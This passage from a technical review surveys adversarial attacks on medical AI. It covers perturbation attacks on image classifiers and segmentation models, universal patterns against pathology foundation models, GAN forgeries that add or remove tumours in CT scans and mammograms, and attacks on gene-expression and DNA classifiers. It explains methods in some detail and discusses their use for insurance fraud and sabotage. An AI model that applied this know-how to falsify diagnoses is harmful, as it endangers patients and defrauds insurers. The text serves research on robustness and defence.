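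For the weighted sum above, the method would change every value by just over 0.66/255. On a real network, it has to run many steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as generally more powerful than the fast gradient sign method but requiring more computation.

### Three medical classifiers in 2018

Finlayson's argument about insurance fraud grew out of an experiment that he and three colleagues first released in 2018. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019) trained three classifiers on public images. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and one melanoma in magnified photographs of skin. Each was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, first trained to classify everyday photographs. On unaltered test images, their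 accuracies were 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%, and their AUROCs were 0.910, 0.937 and 0.858.

The team then ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.02, about five brightness steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell to 0% and AUROC to 0.000 for all three models, so they gave every diseased image a lower score than every healthy one. Their average confidence in these wrong answers was 100.0%, so a rule that sent only uncertain cases to a doctor would have caught none of them. Perturbations computed on separately trained copies of the models reduced the accuracies to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%.

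The team also pasted a visible patch with a calculated pattern onto the images at varying positions and angles, which brought all three accuracies below 1%. A patch might do this just by covering the lesion, so as a control they pasted in pieces of real images that the model had classified most confidently. With these patches accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%, which suggests that the calculated pattern caused most of the drop. The control patches still did some harm. With them, the chest model had an AUROC of only 0.539, close to guessing, even though its accuracy was 92.1%.

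The experiment showed that three networks of a widely used type had no resistance to an attacker with full access. It didn't show how small a change would have been enough, because the team reported results for only one limit on the size of the perturbation. They called the perturbations imperceptible based on looking at the images, and did not test whether radiologists or dermatologists could detect them.

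### A newer model trained on far more data

Chang and colleagues repeated this kind of test on BiomedCLIP, a foundation model trained on 15 million pairs of biomedical images and texts. A user supplies an image and several short descriptions, and the model picks the best match. The team chose 100 images that the model classified correctly, left the descriptions unchanged and ran PGD with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 0.05 for the untargeted attack and 0.32 for the targeted one. A Carlini-Wagner attack, with the total change (the square root of the summed squares) limited to 3, gave similar results of 0.03 and 0.37.

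Training on millions of images had therefore not made the model robust. The targeted result matters more for fraud, because someone who wants payment for a particular treatment needs a particular diagnosis. But that result comes from only 100 images, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.24 and 0.42.

The test also differed from diagnosis. Its seven categories included chest X-ray, bone X-ray, brain MRI and several kinds of tissue slide, and only two named a disease. Many errors must have been mistakes about the type of image, which would be obvious to a clinician and of little use to a fraudster. The attack would work the same way on a choice between "healthy" and "ill", but robust accuracy could be higher or lower.

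Hanif (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Medical Imaging Models*, found that one perturbation can change the answers that conversational medical imaging models give to many different prompts. An attack tested with fixed descriptions may therefore still work when a real user words them differently.

### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues claim that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the same three kinds of image as Finlayson's team and tested perturbation budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy on retinal photographs and chest X-rays to zero. They write that attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255 to be generally successful.

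The figure of 8/255 comes from another team's targeted attacks on everyday photographs, whereas Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, mostly on models with two classes. A targeted attack on ImageNet has to reach one particular class out of 1,000, and the BiomedCLIP results show how much difference that can make even with seven classes. Small untargeted changes also cause errors on everyday photographs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63–69% on ImageNet for the one-step attack with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, compared with 70–99% for Ma and colleagues' one-step attack with a budget of 1/255. Medical images may still be somewhat easier to attack, but the gap is probably much smaller than a factor of eight.

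Before any attack, the chest X-ray model had an accuracy of 94% but an AUROC of only 0.61, so it barely separated collapsed lungs from healthy ones. Its accuracy was probably high because few images in the collection showed disease. An attack that makes this model classify healthy lungs as collapsed is little evidence of how an attack would affect a model that can tell them apart.

Some of the budgets are also too small to matter in practice. At 0.3/255, 20 steps of PGD left the chest model with 0.6% accuracy. But an 8-bit image file stores only whole brightness steps, so a change of 0.3 of a step would disappear when the attacker saved the file. The attack would work only if the attacker could feed numbers straight into the network or use a file format that records finer differences.

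Ma and colleagues offer two reasons for the vulnerability they found. The first is that medical images can have complex textures. They mapped the regions where small changes most affect the loss and found that these were larger in some medical images than in photographs. They accept that texture is only part of the explanation, because photographs can have complex textures too.

They put more weight on the second reason, that the networks are too large for the task. Developers take a network built to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object and train it to find one disease. Inside the network, the medical images produced simpler patterns than photographs did. The team then moved several images in two directions at once, by up to 8/255 in each, and plotted the loss. It rose steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the photographs. A steep loss makes an attack easier, but the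 plots don't show that the network's size caused the steepness. Training smaller networks on the same images and attacking them would have tested the idea, but all of the team's classifiers were ResNet-50s.

Later papers have repeated the claim and added other explanations. Hasan and colleagues cite Dong and colleagues for the view that medical images may be more vulnerable because they are highly standardised and their foregrounds and backgrounds overlap. They also cite Li and colleagues for the scarcity of labelled images and the similarity of backgrounds between scans. These explanations are plausible, but settling the question would require comparing medical and everyday images using the same network, number of classes, attack and budget. Ma and colleagues also found that software could easily detect their altered images, though the attacks were not designed to avoid detection.

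### Attacks on outlines

Many medical models don't give a diagnosis at all. A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as "tumour" or "background", and so draws an outline that doctors can use to measure a tumour or plan radiotherapy. To attack one, the attacker adds up the losses of all the labels:

L(x + δ) = (1/N) · (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N),

where ℓⱼ is the loss for the label of pixel j in the altered image and N is the number of pixels. The gradient methods then work as before, but Chang and colleagues note that the attacker's target is now a whole mask (the map of labels), and that reaching it means optimising many individual pixels.

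Suppose a tumour takes up 500 of an image's 50,176 pixels. To erase it, the attacker has to change 500 labels and leave nearly 50,000 others unchanged. Every input pixel influences many labels, so a change that pushes one part of the tumour towards "background" may push another part away from it. If the attack maximises the unweighted average loss over all pixels, the tumour supplies only 1% of the terms in that average. The loss of a label that is already wrong can also keep growing, so the attack may waste its perturbation budget on labels that no longer need to change. An attacker who cares only about the tumour can give its pixels more weight in the average.

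An attack like this can succeed to varying degrees, commonly measured with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of pixels that two masks share divided by the sum of their sizes. It is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that don't overlap. If the attack removes five of the 500 tumour pixels, the Dice coefficient is still 0.995. If it removes half of them, the coefficient falls to 0.67, but the outline might then have holes that a radiologist would notice.

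A less conspicuous attack would leave a smooth outline in slightly the wrong place. The attacker draws the desired mask and minimises the loss against it, as in a targeted attack on a classifier. If the tumour is round, moving its edge inwards by one pixel changes only about 76 labels but reduces the measured area by 15%. In a three-dimensional scan, the volume of a ball with the same radius would fall by about 22%. That could make a stable tumour appear to be responding to treatment. The Dice coefficient in the two-dimensional image would still be 0.92, so an evaluation that reported only average overlap could miss the attack.

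CT and MRI scans are three-dimensional. An attacker can alter each slice as a separate picture, but neighbouring slices show nearly the same anatomy, and unrelated changes may not combine well in a model that reads the whole volume. Hanif designed an attack for volumes that alters a scan's frequency spectrum rather than directly altering its brightness values. The spectrum describes the volume as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and the attack changes the strengths of those waves before converting the result back into a scan. Hanif reports that this fooled segmentation models more often than existing methods did, with changes that were imperceptible to human observers.

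## Attacks without access to the model, and disease added to or removed from scans

An attacker without the model's parameters can use a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on a substitute model and uses it against the real one. If the attacker can query the real model, they can instead estimate the gradient from its scores. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that causes errors on many different images, so the attacker does not need to see the image beforehand. An attacker can also add a tumour to a scan or remove one without using the model, so that both the software and the radiologist analyse a false image.

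### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker can estimate the slope of a score for one pixel by submitting an image twice, the second time with that pixel slightly brighter, and dividing the change in the score by the change in the pixel. For an X-ray of 50,176 pixels, estimating one gradient this way takes about 50,000 queries, and 20 steps of PGD take about a million. The attacker can use fewer queries by changing all the pixels at once in a random pattern, keeping the change if the score moves in the desired direction and trying another pattern if it doesn't. This still takes many queries, because most random patterns hardly move the score.

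Rounding makes the attacker's job harder. In the weighted-sum example of the previous section, changing one pixel from black to white would change the 98% probability of disease by only 0.02 percentage points, so software that reports whole percentages would show no change. If the software reports only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the attacker learns something only from images close to the cutoff.

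An insurer would probably notice a clinic that sent thousands of nearly identical X-rays, but not an attacker who could run a copy of the software in private. The attacker can also use the model's answers as labels to train a better substitute. Most research on medical images, however, concerns attackers who cannot query the model and have to rely on transfer.

### What makes an attack transfer

Early medical studies of transfer trained the substitute on the same images as the target, which made the attack easier. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, measured how well attacks transfer when the two models have less in common. They tested two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, on photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. Some networks started from parameters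 trained on ImageNet and others from random parameters. The team also split the patients into two halves, so that a substitute could learn from different patients than the target. The budget was about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255.

The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over the two designs and, under attack, over the one-step attack and 20-step PGD.

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
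|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pre-trained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pre-trained, different design | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Randomly started target, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both randomly started, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both randomly started, different design | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Both randomly started, same design, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
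| Both randomly started, different design and patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Pre-training on ImageNet made the retina model more accurate, but also much easier to attack if the attacker's own model was pre-trained too. The attack then worked almost as well as one with full access to the target. When only the target was pre-trained, the same attack lowered its AUROC only from 0.94 to 0.80. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models keep some of what they learned from ImageNet and therefore make similar mistakes. The results across the three kinds of image fit this explanation, since pre-training increased transfer most where it improved accuracy most, and reduced transfer on lymph node images, where it did not improve accuracy.

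Three collections are limited evidence for such a relationship, and another of the team's experiments doesn't fit it. When the team trained the lymph node targets on a tenth of the data, pre-training again failed to improve accuracy but made transfer slightly stronger. The safest conclusion is that shared pre-training can help an attacker a great deal, but its effect varies with the task.

Training the substitute on different patients weakened the attack in nearly every comparison, even though all the images came from the same collection. Training it on another hospital's images would probably weaken the attack further. But keeping the training data private did little to protect a model that had started from public parameters. The score of a pre-trained retina model with its own small training set fell from 0.88 to 0.13 under an attack that used a substitute of the same design trained on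 other patients' images.

Bortsova and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. They shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, which keeps the size of the changes but destroys the pattern, and the AUROC hardly changed at this budget. Larger budgets made the attacks stronger but the changes easier to see. The team therefore doubts that medical models are as easy to attack as Ma and colleagues' white-box results suggest.

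### A large comparison with a doubtful baseline

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, reached a different conclusion about the size of the change. It covered 3,500 combinations of four medical image collections, seven networks, seven attacks and five budgets. Four of the networks were convolutional and three were vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate. The team tested transfer only within each family. Success rates averaged 72% to 82% for convolutional networks and 91% to 93% for transformers.

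Curl and colleagues report that raising the perturbation budget from 2/255, which is almost invisible, to 32/255, which is plainly visible, increased the transfer success rate among convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. They conclude that a success rate is of little use for judging an attack unless researchers also state how much the attack changes the image.

The recommendation is sound, but the experiment is weak support for it. The team used networks trained on ImageNet, with no further training on medical images. They counted every misclassified image as a successful attack and did not report accuracy on unaltered images. A network that has never learned to recognise tissue types would misclassify many images even without an attack, which would keep the success rate high at every budget. In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, where the networks had learned the medical task,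 the budget mattered a lot. Under PGD, the retina model's AUROC fell from 0.72 at a budget of about 1.3 brightness steps to 0.34 at about 7.7.

Curl and colleagues also found that an attack combining the gradients of several networks transferred best, succeeding 92.3% of the time, compared with about 81% for the others. They describe combining all the networks in a family and then testing the attack on that same family. The attack would therefore have used the target's own gradients, so the 92.3% is not good evidence about attacks on hidden models.

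### One pattern for many slides and many models

A universal perturbation has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Attackers usually search for a single pattern δ that raises the average loss over many training images, so that features peculiar to one image cancel out. If they have no access to the target model, the pattern also has to transfer to it from the model they used to find the pattern.

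Pathology is a good place to try this, because many tools now share a few foundation models. Such a model converts each tile of a slide into features, a list of numbers that summarises the tile. Developers then train a small classifier on these features for their own task. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, attacked the features rather than the final answer. If f is the list of features for the original tile and f′ the list for the altered one, their method minimises the cosine similarity

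cos(f, f′) = (f · f′) / (‖f‖ ‖f′‖).

The top line multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies the lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The attacker can do this calculation without any diagnoses or the predictions of the hospital's classifier. The pattern transferred less well when the team used the ordinary classification loss instead.

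The pattern is the size of one tile, 224 by 224 pixels, and starts as all zeros. At each step, the software divides the pattern into 256 small squares, picks 130 of them at random and adds only those parts to five training tiles. It then adjusts the pattern to make the features of the altered tiles less similar to those of the originals, limiting each value to ±20 brightness steps. The random masking prevents the pattern from depending on all its parts working together in one particular model.

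The team also ignored the part of the gradient that passes through the transformer's attention calculation, which relates the squares of a tile to one another and differs between models. Without these two measures, the pattern did more damage to the model it was computed on and less to the others. Removing only the masking reduced transfer the most.

The calculation used 900 tiles and took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. Using 100,000 tiles gave no significant improvement. A pattern of random noise with the same limit had a negligible effect.

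Wang and colleagues computed their main pattern on one foundation model, UNI2-h, using images of bowel tissue. They added the pattern to tiles from other patients and other collections, then ran the altered tiles through models they had not used to compute it. For each model, they had trained a simple classifier on unaltered tiles.

| Model | Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
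| UNI2-h (used to compute the pattern) | Bowel tissue, nine types | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | Bowel tissue, nine types | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Bowel tissue, nine types | 96.42% | 48.69% |
| KimiaNet | LC25000, lung and colon tissue | 92.75% | 46.89% |
| CSCO | LC25000, lung and colon tissue | 83.14% | 20.01% |
| KimiaNet | TCGA, six tumour types | 87.21% | 57.51% |
| CSCO | TCGA, six tumour types | 51.03% | 11.59% |

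The accuracy of the foundation models fell by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points on images from TCGA, a public collection of tumour tissue that the team had not used to compute the pattern. KimiaNet and CSCO are convolutional networks, so the weakness is not confined to vision transformers. The damage varied widely, and Prov-GigaPath still got almost half the bowel tiles right.

Computing the pattern on several models gives the attacker some control over this. The team switched between models every eight steps and tested the result on models outside the group. With a larger group, the damage spread more evenly to outside models, but the damage to each model inside the group was smaller. Unlike Curl and colleagues' combined attack, this test did not use the outside models to compute the pattern.

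There is a similar trade-off between images, as more narrowly fitted perturbations lowered accuracy more on the tiles used to compute them but less on new tiles. Perturbations computed for individual tiles reduced UNI2-h's accuracy to 0% on those tiles but left it at 95% on new ones. Using one pattern for each tissue type reduced accuracy to 1.42% on the training tiles and 29.80% on new tiles of the same type. The universal pattern reduced it to 14.10% on training tiles and 12.27% on new ones.

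### From tiles to diagnoses

Because pathologists diagnose whole slides rather than tiles, Wang and colleagues tested SlideChat, which answers questions about a whole slide by combining the features of its tiles. Its accuracy in predicting whether breast tumours carried the oestrogen receptor, which guides treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Its accuracy over all the slide-level tasks fell from 54.2% to 49.1%.

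The team takes this as evidence that errors in the tiles accumulate instead of averaging out. But a loss of five points is small compared with the losses on single tiles, even though the team had computed this pattern on the same model that SlideChat uses to read its tiles. SlideChat was also wrong on nearly half the questions before the attack, so it had less accuracy to lose.

In these experiments the pattern covered each tile exactly. An attacker who altered a slide before the hospital's software divided it into tiles would have to guess the tile boundaries, and a misaligned pattern might do less harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could build the pattern into glass slides or cover slips, but they added it digitally in their tests.

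The attack suits a saboteur better than a fraudster. It pushes features away from their proper values without aiming at a particular diagnosis, and the wrong answers vary from model to model. A laboratory would also probably notice if its software suddenly misread most of its slides.

Blurring the images before analysis removed most of the effect, but when the team calculated a new pattern that accounted for the blur, the attack worked again. They also trained a detector that recognised 99.66% of altered tiles and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones. They don't report how it performs against a pattern designed to avoid it.

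### Is the pattern invisible?

Wang and colleagues call the changes "visually imperceptible" but report that the same pattern caused "clear visual perturbations" in the TCGA images. They do not explain the difference, and their main experiments did not test whether pathologists could see the pattern.

There are good reasons to doubt the stronger claim. The limit of 20 brightness steps is about 8% of the full range and eight times the limit Bortsova and colleagues chose. On similar tissue images, they found changes of 2.5 steps almost imperceptible and larger ones noticeable. Their judgement was also informal, since they compared the original and altered images side by side themselves. But many pixels in Wang and colleagues' pattern are at the limit of +20 or −20, even after averaging the three colours.

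When the team increased the pattern's contrast, they saw a grid and scattered dark shapes that resembled cell nuclei. They think these shapes arise because all the models rely heavily on nuclei, which pathologists also use to recognise cancer. Small false nuclei might be easy to overlook in crowded tumour tissue but obvious in pale fat, though confirming this would require a test with pathologists.

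A visible pattern can still do harm where software processes slides without anyone looking at them. But the results do not show that a pathologist would miss a pattern this strong. A weaker one would do less damage, because accuracy recovered steadily as the team lowered the limit on the pattern's strength.

### Drawing tumours into lung scans

An attacker can visibly change what a scan shows, as long as the result looks like real anatomy. The attacker can alter even a tiny region as much as they like.

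In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung nodules to CT scans or removes them. A lung nodule is a small round lump that may be cancer. The software uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images.

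During training, the software cut small cubes out of real scans and blanked the middle of each, and a generator learned to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One generator was trained only on cubes containing nodules 10 to 16 millimetres across, so it always fills the gap with a nodule. Another was trained only on cubes with tiny harmless spots, so it fills the gap with healthy-looking lung. The software then adds noise resembling the scanner's own and blends the cube back into the scan. Each cube measures 32 points along each side and makes up about 0.02% of a scan with 157 million points.

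Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. Researchers had added nodules to 30 healthy scans and removed every nodule from another 30. The remaining 20 were unaltered, and half of them showed cancer. The researchers also gave the same scans to a lung cancer screening model that had won a $1 million competition.

The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules, and thought one-third of the added nodules needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. They missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans with nodules removed. These counts come from the team's detailed results; their introduction gives 94% for removals, which would be 85 of 90. The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of unaltered scans, so poor reading does not explain the result. The screening model found cancer in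 all 30 scans with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 with nodules removed, although the team describes the model as completely fooled.

The team then explained the attack to the radiologists and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still accepted 60% of the scans with added cancer and 87% of those with removed cancer. Elsewhere the paper gives 70% and 90%, which match the results if the screening model is counted as a fourth reader. When asked to mark where nodules had been removed, the radiologists recognised only two of the 30 sites they assessed.

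The team also tried a simpler forgery, cutting nodules out of real scans and pasting them into healthy ones. A radiologist identified all ten fakes but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted nodules had the wrong noise and cut across airways. This suggests that the generator contributed something that copying could not, but the test involved only one radiologist, who already knew about the attack.

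The main weakness of the study is its size. The test in which readers were warned used 15 readings of each kind of scan, so the fall from 99% to 60% for added nodules is convincing but imprecise. All the scans came from the same public collection that the team used to train the generators. The alterations might have been easier to spot in scans from a machine the generators had not been trained on.

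### Testing radiologists on altered mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) found in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that adding cancer to mammograms or removing it can also deceive software and specialists. They trained a diagnostic model on mammograms from a group of 1,284 women and used GANs to make cancerous images look healthy and healthy ones look cancerous. The model had correctly classified 363 of the original test images, but it misdiagnosed the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases and adding it in 209 of 319.

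Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and labelled each as real, not real or unsure. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of original and altered images, with a third image highlighting the differences, and repeated the test on 440 new images.

| Years of experience | Altered images recognised, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
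|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Zhou and colleagues think that better training could help, and the radiologist with 12 years of experience did improve with little loss of accuracy on real images. Averaged over all five radiologists, however, recognition of altered images rose only from 46% to 49%, while recognition of real images fell from 83% to 78%. Some of the apparent improvement came from the radiologists becoming more suspicious of every image.

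False alarms matter more in a clinic, where altered images would be rare. The radiologist who recognised 71% of the altered images also failed to accept 6% of the real ones. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, a radiologist with those rates would question about 60 real mammograms and have a 71% chance of catching the altered one.

The study does not show how many patients would have been misdiagnosed, because the radiologists judged only whether the images were real. The question also alerted them to possible fakes, so radiologists at work might recognise fewer altered images. However, the radiologists in the study saw the mammograms at less than a third of the original number of pixels. A convincing alteration would be harder to produce at full resolution, because GANs tend to become unstable with large images.

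### Why a human reader offers less protection

If a perturbation makes software report cancer in a mammogram that still looks healthy, a radiologist who reads the image independently has reason to question the result. But if someone has drawn a tumour into the scan, both the software and the radiologist detect it. A second radiologist reading the same file would probably report it too, but their agreement would not be independent confirmation because all three readings rely on the same forged image.

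Neither a better model nor resistance to small perturbations solves this problem, because the model is correctly reading false content. Zhou and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.82 for telling cancer from healthy tissue on the real images. On the altered images, its AUROC was 0.94 when they scored it by whether each image now appeared to show cancer.

Bortsova and colleagues considered perturbations the more likely threat because it is hard to guarantee that generated anatomy will look real, and the generators may need a lot of data. This view was reasonable in 2021, although the obstacles were already modest. Mirsky and colleagues trained their generator for adding nodules with 169 real examples and one graphics card, and training took 26 hours. The 2026 study with ChatGPT and RoentGen found that more recent image generators can produce whole X-rays that many radiologists accept as real.

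Software might recognise alterations that people miss. Detection methods for photographs often look for breaks in the noise that a camera leaves in every picture. The one that Mirsky and colleagues tried on their altered scans did not work without modification, because a CT scanner calculates its images from many X-ray measurements, which changes the noise. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) compared machine-learning detectors for altered medical images. Repeats of the two reader studies with other radiologists and newer generators are harder to find, so it is uncertain how well specialists would detect alterations today.

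Evidence from outside the image is more dependable. An earlier scan, a repeat scan or a biopsy can expose a fake tumour, and a digital signature from the scanner would show that someone had changed the file. An erased tumour is more dangerous in this respect, because a doctor who sees a healthy-looking scan has little reason to order another test.

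## Attacks on models that read gene expression and DNA

Nobody can check a gene expression profile by eye, so researchers who attack a model that uses one need another way to measure how small a change is.

An active gene produces RNA copies of itself. Laboratories measure gene expression by sequencing the RNA in a sample and counting the fragments that come from each gene. The result for a patient's tumour is a list of roughly 20,000 numbers. Single-cell RNA sequencing produces such a list for each of thousands of cells, and a classifier then labels each cell, for example as a B cell (a kind of immune cell) or a malignant cell. Other models read the genetic sequence itself, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, for example to identify a virus's lineage.

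### Why image attacks do not carry over

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel of an image slightly. It is poorly suited to raw expression data, because the counts are whole numbers and, in single cells, mostly zeros. A count cannot change by less than one, and if an attacker raised every zero to one, any program that counted the zeros would detect the change. Classifiers usually work on logarithms of the counts, which can be changed by tiny amounts, but an attacker who has to supply the counts cannot make such small changes.

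The expression levels of different genes also depend on one another. Cells build ribosomes, which make proteins, from dozens of parts, and the expression levels of the genes for those parts tend to rise and fall together. An attack that raised half of these levels and lowered the rest could produce a profile that no living cell would have.

DNA letters are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one slightly. A model converts each letter or short run of letters into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers, but the altered embedding will usually not correspond to any letter or run of letters.

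The budget therefore has to count changes. For gene expression, it can be the number of genes altered and how much the expression of each changes, preferably within the range seen in real cells. For DNA, *GenoArmory* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for DNA models, limits the distance between the original and altered sequences. If the attacker may only replace letters, this distance can be the number of letters replaced, so GATTACA and GACTACA are at a distance of 1.

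A small change to a DNA sequence is less certain to preserve the correct label than a small change to an image. Slightly brightening some pixels in a chest image does not affect whether the patient has pneumonia, but changing one letter of DNA can disable a gene. The correct label may then change too, and the model may be right to change its answer. *Enhancing Genomic Foundation Model Robustness through Iterative Black-Box Adversarial Training* (2025) addresses this with biological rules that require the attack to roughly preserve the share of G and C, leave known functional patterns unchanged and favour the substitutions that are most common in nature. Under these rules, the attack could still fool a DNA classifier by replacing two or three letters out of 300.

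An attacker can also keep a profile plausible by borrowing values from a real sample. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024) used this approach in *FIMBA* to attack five classifiers that detect cancer or COVID-19 from gene expression. For each sample, their method finds the most similar sample that the classifier already misclassifies. It then selects the most influential genes using SHAP values, which estimate how much each gene contributes to a prediction, and moves only those genes towards their values in the misclassified sample. The budget is the number of genes changed. The attacker needs similar data and some queries to the model, but not its parameters. In their experiments, changing any single gene did little damage, but changing several together did much more.

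The main tumour collection in their cancer data had few healthy samples, so they added healthy tissue from another project. A classifier trained on this mixture may partly have learned to tell the two projects apart, so an attack on it may partly exploit differences between laboratories rather than between healthy and cancerous tissue.

### How one gene can change a cell's label

Many single-cell classifiers rely on marker genes, which are typically active in one type of cell. Suppose a simplified classifier compares two averages, one over three markers for B cells and one over three markers for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. It first standardises each gene by subtracting the gene's mean over all cells and dividing by its standard deviation. If a gene is simply on or off, and it is on in a fraction p of the cells, its standardised values are

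√((1 − p)/p) when on, and −√(p/(1 − p)) when off.

Let each B-cell marker be on in 20% of cells, so that its value is 2 when on. Let each endothelial marker be on in only 2% of cells, which gives 7 when on and about −0.14 when off. A B cell with all its own markers on and the endothelial markers off has an average of 2 for "B cell" and −0.14 for "endothelial". Now an attacker switches on a single endothelial marker, the gene ICAM1. The endothelial average becomes

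(7 − 0.14 − 0.14) / 3 ≈ 2.24,

and the label changes, although all three B-cell markers are still on. ICAM1 has this much influence because it is rarely active, so standardising turns an ordinary "on" into an extreme value.

Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025), in *adverSCarial*, found that switching on ICAM1 in a group of B cells made a published classifier, scType, relabel the group as endothelial. Activated B cells do produce ICAM1, so its expression in B cells is not implausible in itself.

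### Testing five single-cell classifiers

The adverSCarial software attacks a whole cluster at a time, meaning all the cells that the analysis has grouped together as one type. The user can set a gene's expression to the 1st or 99th percentile of its values in the dataset, which imitates switching the gene off or on, or shift it by a number of deciles. The user can also add random noise, or insert values far outside the dataset's range to imitate a processing error.

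The single-gene attack looks for genes that change the cluster's label when altered alone. Testing 20,000 genes individually, at ten seconds each, would take about 55 hours. The software instead alters the genes in 100 groups, then repeatedly halves any group that changes the label until one gene remains. If there is only one such gene, this takes less than 20 minutes. The method can miss a gene if altering the rest of its group cancels out its effect, so finding no attack does not prove that there is none.

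The max-change attack alters as many genes as possible without changing the classifier's label. The genes it has to leave alone form the cluster's signature. Against scType, it could switch on all but nine genes in one cluster of B cells without changing the "B cell" label. The classifier keeps giving a confident label to data that no longer resemble a cell of that type, which is a different fault from the one that evasion attacks usually reveal.

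Between these extremes is cluster-based gradient descent, which needs only the classifier's scores. It alters one gene slightly, reclassifies the cells and checks whether the gap between the most likely and second most likely cell type has narrowed. It then moves the gene in whichever direction narrows the gap, skips it if nothing happens, and goes on to the next gene until the second type wins. A positive value x becomes

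(1 + α)x + ε or (1 − α)x − ε,

where α and ε set the size of the step. (This ε limits one step, not the whole attack.) With both at 0.5, a value of 2 becomes 3.5 or 0.5. With both at 10 it becomes 32 or −28, which is far outside anything a real cell would show on the standardised logarithmic scales common in this field. Two further modes try random combinations of changes, or every combination for a handful of genes.

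Fievet and colleagues tested three published classifiers and two they built themselves. The table gives their results for blood cells. The single-gene columns count successful attacks across nine cell types. The last column gives the number of genes that gradient descent altered, with α and ε both set to 1, before the classifier changed its label for one type of monocyte.

| Classifier | Method | One gene switched on or off | One gene set to an aberrant value | Genes altered by gradient descent |
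|---|---|---|---|---|
| scType | Scores for known marker genes | 185 | More than 1,500 | 4 |
| CHETAH | Stepwise comparison with reference cell types | 2 | 4 | Not tested |
| scAnnotatR | Support vector machines on selected genes | 6 | 80 | 9 |
| scRF | Random forest, a vote of 500 decision trees | 0 | 0 | 290 |
| scMLP | Small neural network | 0 | About 200,000 | 296 |

The blood data contained roughly 13,700 genes, so with nine cell types and two directions there were about 247,000 possible single-gene attacks of each kind. The 185 that succeeded against scType are less than 0.1% of these, while the 200,000 that succeeded against the neural network are about 80%, so an aberrant value in almost any gene would make the network misclassify cells. Fievet and colleagues explain that a neural network multiplies its inputs, so one huge value can outweigh the rest, whereas a decision tree only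 checks whether a value is above a threshold.

The max-change attack exposes weaknesses in every classifier, including the random forest, which looks safest. In one cluster of breast cancer cells from a lymph node, the attack could alter all but 4,506 genes without changing the random forest's label, and all but 793 without changing CHETAH's. For every classifier, there was at least one combination of cell type and alteration where the attack could change every gene in every cell without changing the label.

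The blood data came from 2,700 cells of one healthy donor. The other three datasets each had 10,000 to 11,000 cells, from breast cancer that had spread to a lymph node, breast cancer that had spread to the liver, and fetal kidneys. The next table shows how many genes gradient descent had to alter in each, with the new label in brackets.

| Cells attacked | scAnnotatR, small steps (0.5) | scMLP, small steps (0.5) | scMLP, large steps (10) |
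|---|---|---|---|
| Blood: CD8 T cells | 10 (memory CD4 T cell) | 151 (natural killer cell) | 3 |
| Lymph node: muscle cells of blood vessels | 17 (fibroblast) | 2,121 (fibroblast) | 43 |
| Kidney: mesenchymal cells | 20 (kidney cell) | 1,109 (kidney epithelial cell) | 55 |
| Liver: macrophages | 28 (malignant cell) | 1,806 (monocyte) | 65 |

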